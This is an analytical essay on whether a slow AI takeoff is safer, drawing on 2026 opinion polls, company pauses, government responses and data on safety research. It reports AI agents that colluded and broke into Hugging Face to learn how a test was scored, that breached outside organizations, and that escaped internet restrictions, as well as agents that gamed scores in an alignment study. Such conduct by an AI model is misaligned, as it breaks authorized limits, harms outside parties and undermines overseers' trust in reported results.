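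The reaction to Kimi K3 in July 2026 fits her account. The model topped a popular programming ranking, and NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, took the latest developments as proof that the country must not slow AI down with excessive regulation. The same model was well behind on cyber skills in joint British and American tests, which offered some reassurance, but only about that field.

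If Qian is right, a developer with a real lead of nine months might be no more cautious than one with a lead of four. Developers could then cut corners in a fast takeoff too, because they might fear that a rival is close even when it isn't. But an exaggerated fear is easier to correct than a real threat is to remove, and a slow takeoff would give more time to show developers that they had overestimated their rivals.

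## Do visible failures increase caution?

AI companies slowed some of their work several times in 2026, mostly after their own systems had misbehaved. The argument that a slow takeoff is safer depends on reactions like these, because small failures are supposed to alarm people in time to prevent a large one. If people get used to failures instead, their reactions to similar failures should weaken over time.

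### Has the public become more worried?

Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on opinion about AI are rare. The best series are American, and the longest yearly one is in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Pew asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It surveyed 3,488 adults in late June 2026, shortly before the year's main incidents. Gallup asked people for *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each.

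In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) repeated the question with 1,989 adults that November, and MarketingProfs reported the results of another survey of 1,110 adults from late 2024.

Two other poll series cover the months around the incidents. Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports answers from late September, and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reports earlier ones. Reuters and Ipsos have asked since March 2026 whether AI is having a negative impact on society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

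| Series | Answer counted | Share giving it |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 37% (2021), 38% (2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup | More harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| YouGov | Very or somewhat concerned about human extinction | 46% (April 2023), 43% (November 2023), 36% (late 2024) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | More harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
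| The Straits Times (Reuters/Ipsos) | Negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026), 39% (September 2026) |

In Pew's series, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI changed almost entirely between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT made AI familiar to most people. Over the next three years, AI improved greatly but the share barely moved. We would expect this pattern if people judge AI against the systems of a few years earlier. But the question doesn't measure whether people who were already more concerned than excited became more worried.

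The flat total also combines opposite trends in different age groups. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. Both groups lived through the same three years of AI progress, so gradual change doesn't seem to affect everyone the same way.

YouGov's figures are the best evidence of complacency in these polls. Concern about extinction fell by ten points between April 2023 and late 2024, even as AI became more capable. The starting point may have been unusually high, because the open letter calling for a six-month pause had appeared only weeks before the first survey. Concern also recovered somewhat later. YouGov found in 2025 that it had risen since March, and Gallup's measure fell by nine points and then regained eight. If people had simply got used to AI, we wouldn't expect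 their concern to return.

The incidents can't explain most of this recovery, because much of it came before them. Quinnipiac's measure rose eleven points between April 2025 and March 2026, and was two points lower in September, after the incidents. Samples of about 1,400 and 1,200 people can easily differ by four points by chance, so these polls are evidence against a large jump in worry but can't rule out a small one. The three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos series could also be chance.

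People seem to have become warier mostly because they expect AI to hurt their job prospects. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% over the same eleven months. In *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, Saad (2026) reports that 27% of workers now worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier.

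The incidents may still have changed which dangers people think about. In an October poll described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for the loss of many jobs and 33% for human extinction. But without earlier results for the same question, we can't tell how much of the concern about hacking is new.

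### Worry and priority

By autumn 2026, most Americans wanted AI companies to be more careful. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing AI development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. In October, 64% said AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping it under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

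Public support for restricting AI depends on the options a poll offers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until people could evaluate its safety, and another 47% chose to slow down. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. The two results are compatible because a temporary stop for a stated purpose is a much smaller step than a permanent one.

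Few people treat the issue as a priority, however. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026. Of those voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely and left AI off that list. Those who expected extinction were therefore only slightly more likely than everyone else to list AI, at about 7% compared with 5% to 6%.

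The title of that piece is slightly overstated, because people can care about something they think they can't influence. Some may also expect extinction to be a century or more away. Either would help explain why the cost of living comes first for voters. In a July survey by Puck (2026), 45% of them put it first or second, and 4% put AI there.

Surveys give higher figures when people can name many issues. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 44% of voters in October said AI was very important to their vote, which placed it eleventh of sixteen issues. The economy came first, with 84%. An AP-NORC survey from the same month found 35% for AI and 85% for the economy, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The wording differs too much for these surveys to show whether AI became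 a higher priority after the incidents, but they suggest that politicians risked little by ignoring public worry about AI.

Data centers are an exception. Pew found that 61% of voters dislike political leaders who support building them nearby, and only 8% like them. Local opposition could slow AI by limiting its computing power. But the opposition comes from concerns such as noise that have little to do with dangerous systems, so it would give developers no reason to test their models more carefully.

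### What the agents did in 2026

The most serious known incident ran from 11 to 13 July, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents probably were. METR later reported that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to find out how the test was scored.

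On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth incident. Agents also reached the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, without authorization. Meta and Google disclosed breaches of their own, and in September OpenAI reported that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer.

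On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was still in training got around restrictions on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run and described the incident publicly within about five days.

These failures came while AI was still too weak to cause a catastrophe, as people who favor a slow takeoff expect. But they were less visible than they could have been. Months passed between Anthropic's first break-in and its disclosure, and the victim, not the developer, first reported the July attack. Disclosures may also have increased after July partly because companies had begun to search their records more carefully, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that incidents became more common.

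### What the companies did about it

OpenAI announced on 18 August a two-week pause in the reinforcement-learning training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model so far, at first to selected customers. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted cyber tests by outside evaluators.

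After the September incident, OpenAI went further and said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models wherever they could use tools, such as a web browser. Reports emerged a few days later that it had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized limits.

| | After the July attack | After the September incident |
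|---|---|---|
| Scale of the failure | About 700 agents attacked another company | One agent contacted an outside chatbot |
| Who reported it first | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| What OpenAI paused | Training for release, and its largest planned run | All tool use by its most capable models in training, testing and operation |
| Announced length | Two weeks for most of it | Until OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |
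| Next major release | Began on 3 September | Shelved |

Comparing these two failures is the closest thing to a direct test in the record. The second failure looks much smaller than the first, but OpenAI reacted to it more strongly. OpenAI also found and reported the second problem itself. If the company were becoming complacent, we would expect a weaker reaction.

The comparison has weaknesses. The Associated Press linked the September pause to the agents that had probed government websites during the summer, so OpenAI may have been responding to several incidents at once. The model was also more capable. On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. Even a company that had become no more cautious should react more strongly when a more capable system escapes its limits.

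The August pause was a strong reaction, but it also didn't solve the problem. The next failure came 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run. The company noticed that failure quickly, which suggests it had learned something.

OpenAI and Anthropic paused work on more powerful systems instead of only withdrawing the product that had failed. This was better targeted than the large, misdirected response one might have expected after Covid. But the pauses were voluntary. The companies decided when to stop, what the pause covered and when it was safe to continue, and competitors had no duty to pause.

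### What governments did

Very little of the official response forces developers to change what they do. The main US rules that bind them are state laws passed before July. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. These laws could make later failures harder to hide, but they aren't evidence that the 2026 incidents made legislators more careful.

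Official inquiries can force companies to hand over information, but they don't limit what companies may build. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating the leading AI companies. According to Axios, that inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI in September in direct response to the attack.

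On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", as The Pulse of NH reports, and opposes slowing development because he fears China would gain an advantage. A company that found the accord burdensome could therefore expect little pressure from him to comply.

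In September, the United States and China also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It could help prevent a misunderstanding if one country's agents attacked the other's systems, but it doesn't require either country to prevent such attacks.

In September, more than two months after the Hugging Face attack, The Straits Times reported that there was little chance of Congress acting quickly, partly because the House of Representatives was in recess until November. Two months is a short time for a legislature, but it would be a third of a six-month takeoff.

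The European Union, however, postponed its binding requirements for high-risk AI systems on 27 July, two weeks after the attack, until December 2027 and August 2028. Legislators had started work on the change in 2025, so it wasn't a reaction to the incidents, and the requirements mostly concern uses such as hiring and lending. But the delay shows that rules that look settled can be weakened while AI is becoming more capable. In February, before any of these incidents became public, Anthropic had likewise dropped its pledge to pause.

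### Learning or complacency?

Visible failures affect caution differently in companies, governments and the public. OpenAI's behavior suggests that it learned from them, because its second pause was broader than its first and had no fixed end. Its August pause was short, but in November both OpenAI and Anthropic were still proposing limits on how quickly AI should advance, and Anthropic had postponed training its next model.

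Governments paid more attention as the months passed, but mostly through inquiries and voluntary promises. This response is too mixed to confirm either prediction. The inquiries and the negotiated accord suggest that governments were not complacent, but they would probably have written more into law if they had learned a lasting lesson.

Worry about AI had already risen before July and stayed near that level after the incidents, so the polls show neither growing alarm nor growing indifference. A single before-and-after comparison can't show whether people would react less to a second wave of incidents, and by late September most people had heard about several at once. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% also said they had followed the news of AI executives calling for a slowdown, so even a clear rise in worry might have come from those warnings rather than from the incidents.

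A rough calculation shows that one pair of incidents is limited evidence of whether companies learn from failures or grow complacent. Suppose someone starts with a 50% chance on each, and expects a stronger second reaction with 80% probability if companies learn and 30% if they grow complacent. After seeing OpenAI's stronger second reaction, they should put the chance of learning at about 73%. But even a complacent company might react more strongly if its models had become more dangerous. If that raises the 30% to 60%, the chance of learning is only about 57%.

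The public record of incidents is also biased, because a complacent company would be less likely to look for failures, recognize them as serious or report them. The record would then omit the failures that companies ignored, making companies look more responsive than they are. Anthropic's delay in reporting its first break-ins shows that such gaps can last for months. Mandatory incident reporting would reduce this bias if companies also had to look for incidents.

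Speed matters even if companies learn from failures. OpenAI announced its first pause more than five weeks after the attack on Hugging Face began, and a delay that long would take up more than half of a two-month takeoff. The company reactions of 2026 therefore give some support to the case for a slow takeoff. But those reactions depended on a few executives choosing to stop, and most of the official measures that followed would not prevent those executives from choosing differently next time.

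## Is the extra time spent on safety?

OpenAI used its two-week pause in August to harden its research systems and extend its monitoring, which is roughly what people who favor a slow takeoff hope developers will do with extra time. But a slow takeoff would last years, and developers will spend the rest of that time on ordinary research. Critics expect most of that research to be aimed at making models more capable.

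It is hard to measure how much of the extra time goes to safety because people don't agree on what counts as safety research. ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks AI research, found no accepted standard and had to write its own definition. Safety research also overlaps with commercial work. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

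### Papers and people

The clearest trend is in research papers. One group used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 on. The model counted papers on misalignment and the safety of frontier systems, and put work on fairness or truthfulness in other categories.

| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
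|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* covers AI research more broadly and finds that safety makes up a very small share of it. But its data end in 2023, before most of the growth at the conferences.

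Published papers are a poor guide to what companies do in private. A company has commercial reasons to keep its capability research secret, so safety probably makes up a larger share of the research it publishes than of all the research it does. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures the published share, and its author doubts that this share tracks what people really want to know.

Staff numbers have grown more slowly. One estimate put the field at about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, of whom about 600 did technical research and 500 worked on governance, advocacy and the like. The estimate includes some people who mostly work on other things, and it misses many safety researchers because it counts only people at organizations known for safety work. Of 954 safety papers from 2026 that the conference group could check in full, only 150 had a confirmed link to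 a safety organization or funder on its list.

### Has safety work grown hundreds of times?

In 2014 Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought a slow takeoff might bring hundreds of times more safety work. The growth in papers comes closest to that, since the conferences accepted 111 times as many safety papers in 2026 as in 2019. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord were comparing new work with all the work already done, which is a harder test. From 2023 to 2026 the conferences accepted 2,214 safety papers, about 19 times the 114 accepted in the previous four years.

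The staff estimate implies that about 56 people did technical safety research in 2014, so their number has grown elevenfold. The true growth is probably larger, because the estimate assumes that every organization has always been its present size. But even if only ten people did this work in 2014, their number has grown about 62-fold.

The forecast could still be right despite these figures, because Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected the surge once people saw the danger as imminent, during a takeoff that many people would say hasn't begun. But growth would have to speed up. Technical staff numbers have been growing by about 21% a year, and at that rate a two-hundredfold increase would take 28 years. For it to happen within a ten-year takeoff, they would have to grow by about 70% a year.

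### Money and computing power

No one has a reliable total for safety spending, but the known sums are small compared with the companies' revenue. In February 2026 OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research set up by the UK's AISI (Business Today, 2026). OpenAI said the grant helped make the fund one of the largest of its kind. At its revenue rate at the end of 2025, OpenAI took in that much in a little over three hours. If each of the 1,100 people in the staff estimate cost $300,000 a year, the whole field would cost $330 million a year, less than 2% of OpenAI's annual revenue at that rate.

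The best figure for computing power comes from Anthropic, which used about 6% of its AI research compute for safety in a sample week in July 2026, as Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it classed work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company also warns that compute is an imperfect measure, since some safety research depends more on people than on chips.

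OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a larger number, but it measures something different. It estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as running the models being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that OpenAI didn't say how much of its total compute it monitors. If it monitored a tenth, monitoring would use the equivalent of 2% of the total. Monitoring also protects people from today's models but does only a little to show how to align later ones.

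Meta hasn't offered a comparable figure. Mark Zuckerberg said that most of Meta's compute goes to serving users rather than to AI that improves itself, according to The Free Press Journal's *Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities*. That limits capability research, but the compute used to serve users doesn't go to safety research either.

### The 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023

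In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team.

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They said the team never got anywhere near 20%, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. But Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote publicly when he left that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

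The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. It also applied only to compute that OpenAI already had. Suppose the company had 100 units of compute in the first year and tripled that amount every year. Over four years it would have 4,000 units, and it could keep its promise by giving the team 20, or 0.5%.

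### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's 6% is a measurement, not a promise, and so far the public has only the company's word for it. Outside evaluators may eventually check it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says the evaluators it has promised to admit will have about as much access as its own risk teams and will monitor figures like this one. OpenAI says it is investing "aggressively" in alignment research, but its August statement gives no share that anyone could check.

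Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a fuller system in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. A company would log every job that runs on its chips, sort the jobs into capability work and other work, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. Any job that helps capability at all would count as capability work, so a company couldn't relabel a profitable project as safety.

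They think the basic version couldn't reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would be tolerable for a rule that capped capability research at 20%, but it would be as large as Anthropic's whole safety share. Such a cap also wouldn't guarantee more safety research. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company under a cap uses 51% of its compute to serve customers.

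A direct commitment would avoid that problem. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) wants companies to devote 25% of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on Epoch's index. GPT-6 Astra scores 169, so if scores rise about 15 points a year, companies would have almost two and a half years. ptd bases the 25% on a rough comparison with safety costs at nuclear plants and admits that it wouldn't be enough.

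### Research that had to wait for better models

Measuring safety effort by year may miss how much more useful later work is. In the conference data, the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022 was adversarial robustness, the study of how models fail on inputs designed to cause errors. There were almost no papers then on monitoring, scheming or tests for dangerous capabilities. Researchers couldn't do much experimental work on scheming until models could scheme. This fits Cotton-Barratt and Ord's view that it is hard to tell early on which research will be useful later.

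Capable models can also do some of the safety research. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), released in April, Claude agents looked for ways to use weak models to supervise stronger ones. A larger study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) followed in August, titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Its title is now the more modest *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, without the word "reliably".

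Chen and colleagues chose ten known faults, including deception, agreeing with whatever the user believes, and giving in to tricks that bypass safeguards. For each fault they picked a small open-weight model, and five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to fix it. An agent would read the literature, propose a method, train the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and get back a score. The agents shared their results, but they weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the test questions. The researchers rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

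According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one. For all ten faults, the best method also did better than the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They covered seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents produced a method that beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. Researchers at the leading companies, with more time and resources, might also have done better.

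Anthropic's chart for deception shows that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six human researchers closed 20% on average. But Anthropic says the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Cost may matter more than whether the agents or the humans won. Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips used for training. One human hour therefore cost as much as about 37 agent hours. If agents can do useful alignment research, they could provide the increase that Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected, even if the number of people keeps growing slowly.

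In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix the same ten faults in an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. After 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The case for a slow takeoff relies on this kind of bootstrapping. But Sonnet 5 was only two points behind Opus 4.8 on Epoch's index, or about seven weeks of progress, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The test also covered only these ten faults, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with many others.

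### Where automated research could fall behind

All ten faults already had tests. An undiscovered fault has no test, so the agents would have no test result to improve. Chen and colleagues also worry about speed, because some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days. In one week, a chip can run 336 half-hour experiments one after another, but only three two-day experiments. Capability research often gets quicker feedback, so alignment could keep improving and still fall behind capabilities.

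Chen and colleagues also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they say these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated alignment research could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. Much of the research involves judgments that are hard to check, such as whether the evidence shows that a new model is safe. AI agents could make systematic mistakes that neither they nor people notice, which would leave developers confident in a misaligned model. More research would make this worse if it mainly increased developers' confidence.

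### A constant share of a growing total

If a company always uses 6% of its research compute for safety and its total research compute triples every year, its safety compute triples too. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the amount needed grows. In the table, 6 units are enough at the start, and the amount needed then quadruples every year.

| Year | Total | Safety at 6% | Needed | Need met | Share required |
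|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 6 | 6 | 100% | 6% |
| 1 | 300 | 18 | 24 | 75% | 8% |
| 2 | 900 | 54 | 96 | 56% | 11% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 162 | 384 | 42% | 14% |

After three years the company does 27 times as much safety work as at the start but meets less than half of the need. If the need only doubled every year, it would be 48 units by then, and the company would be doing far more than enough safety work. Nobody knows which case is more realistic. More capable models can fail in more ways and do more harm, but they may also make each unit of safety research more productive.

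The total can't keep growing this fast. Epoch AI published an estimate that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so its compute can grow faster than everyone else's for a while. Once the leading companies use most of the world's supply, their growth will depend on how fast factories make chips. Safety compute will then grow more slowly too, unless its share rises.

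A longer takeoff doesn't necessarily add any safety compute. Suppose safety research gets 6% of research compute and capability research gets the rest. If it takes 940 units of capability research to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, developers will do 60 units of safety research on the way, whether they take one year or ten. The extra years do give people more time to think and to do work that has to happen in sequence. But safety compute increases only if its share rises or if the takeoff needs more capability research.

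A developer could take the extra compute for safety research from customers instead of from capability research. Gan (2026) models this in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, with each new capability arriving on the same date as before. In his main case, taking the compute mostly early in the takeoff cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule he tested that also cuts capability research.

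In this model, more effort alone achieves nearly as much as more of both effort and time. But Gan limits how long a rule may delay any capability, so we can't tell from the model what a much longer delay would add. In his separate model of the race, a common rule for all developers made the takeoff almost four times as long and cut the risk much further.
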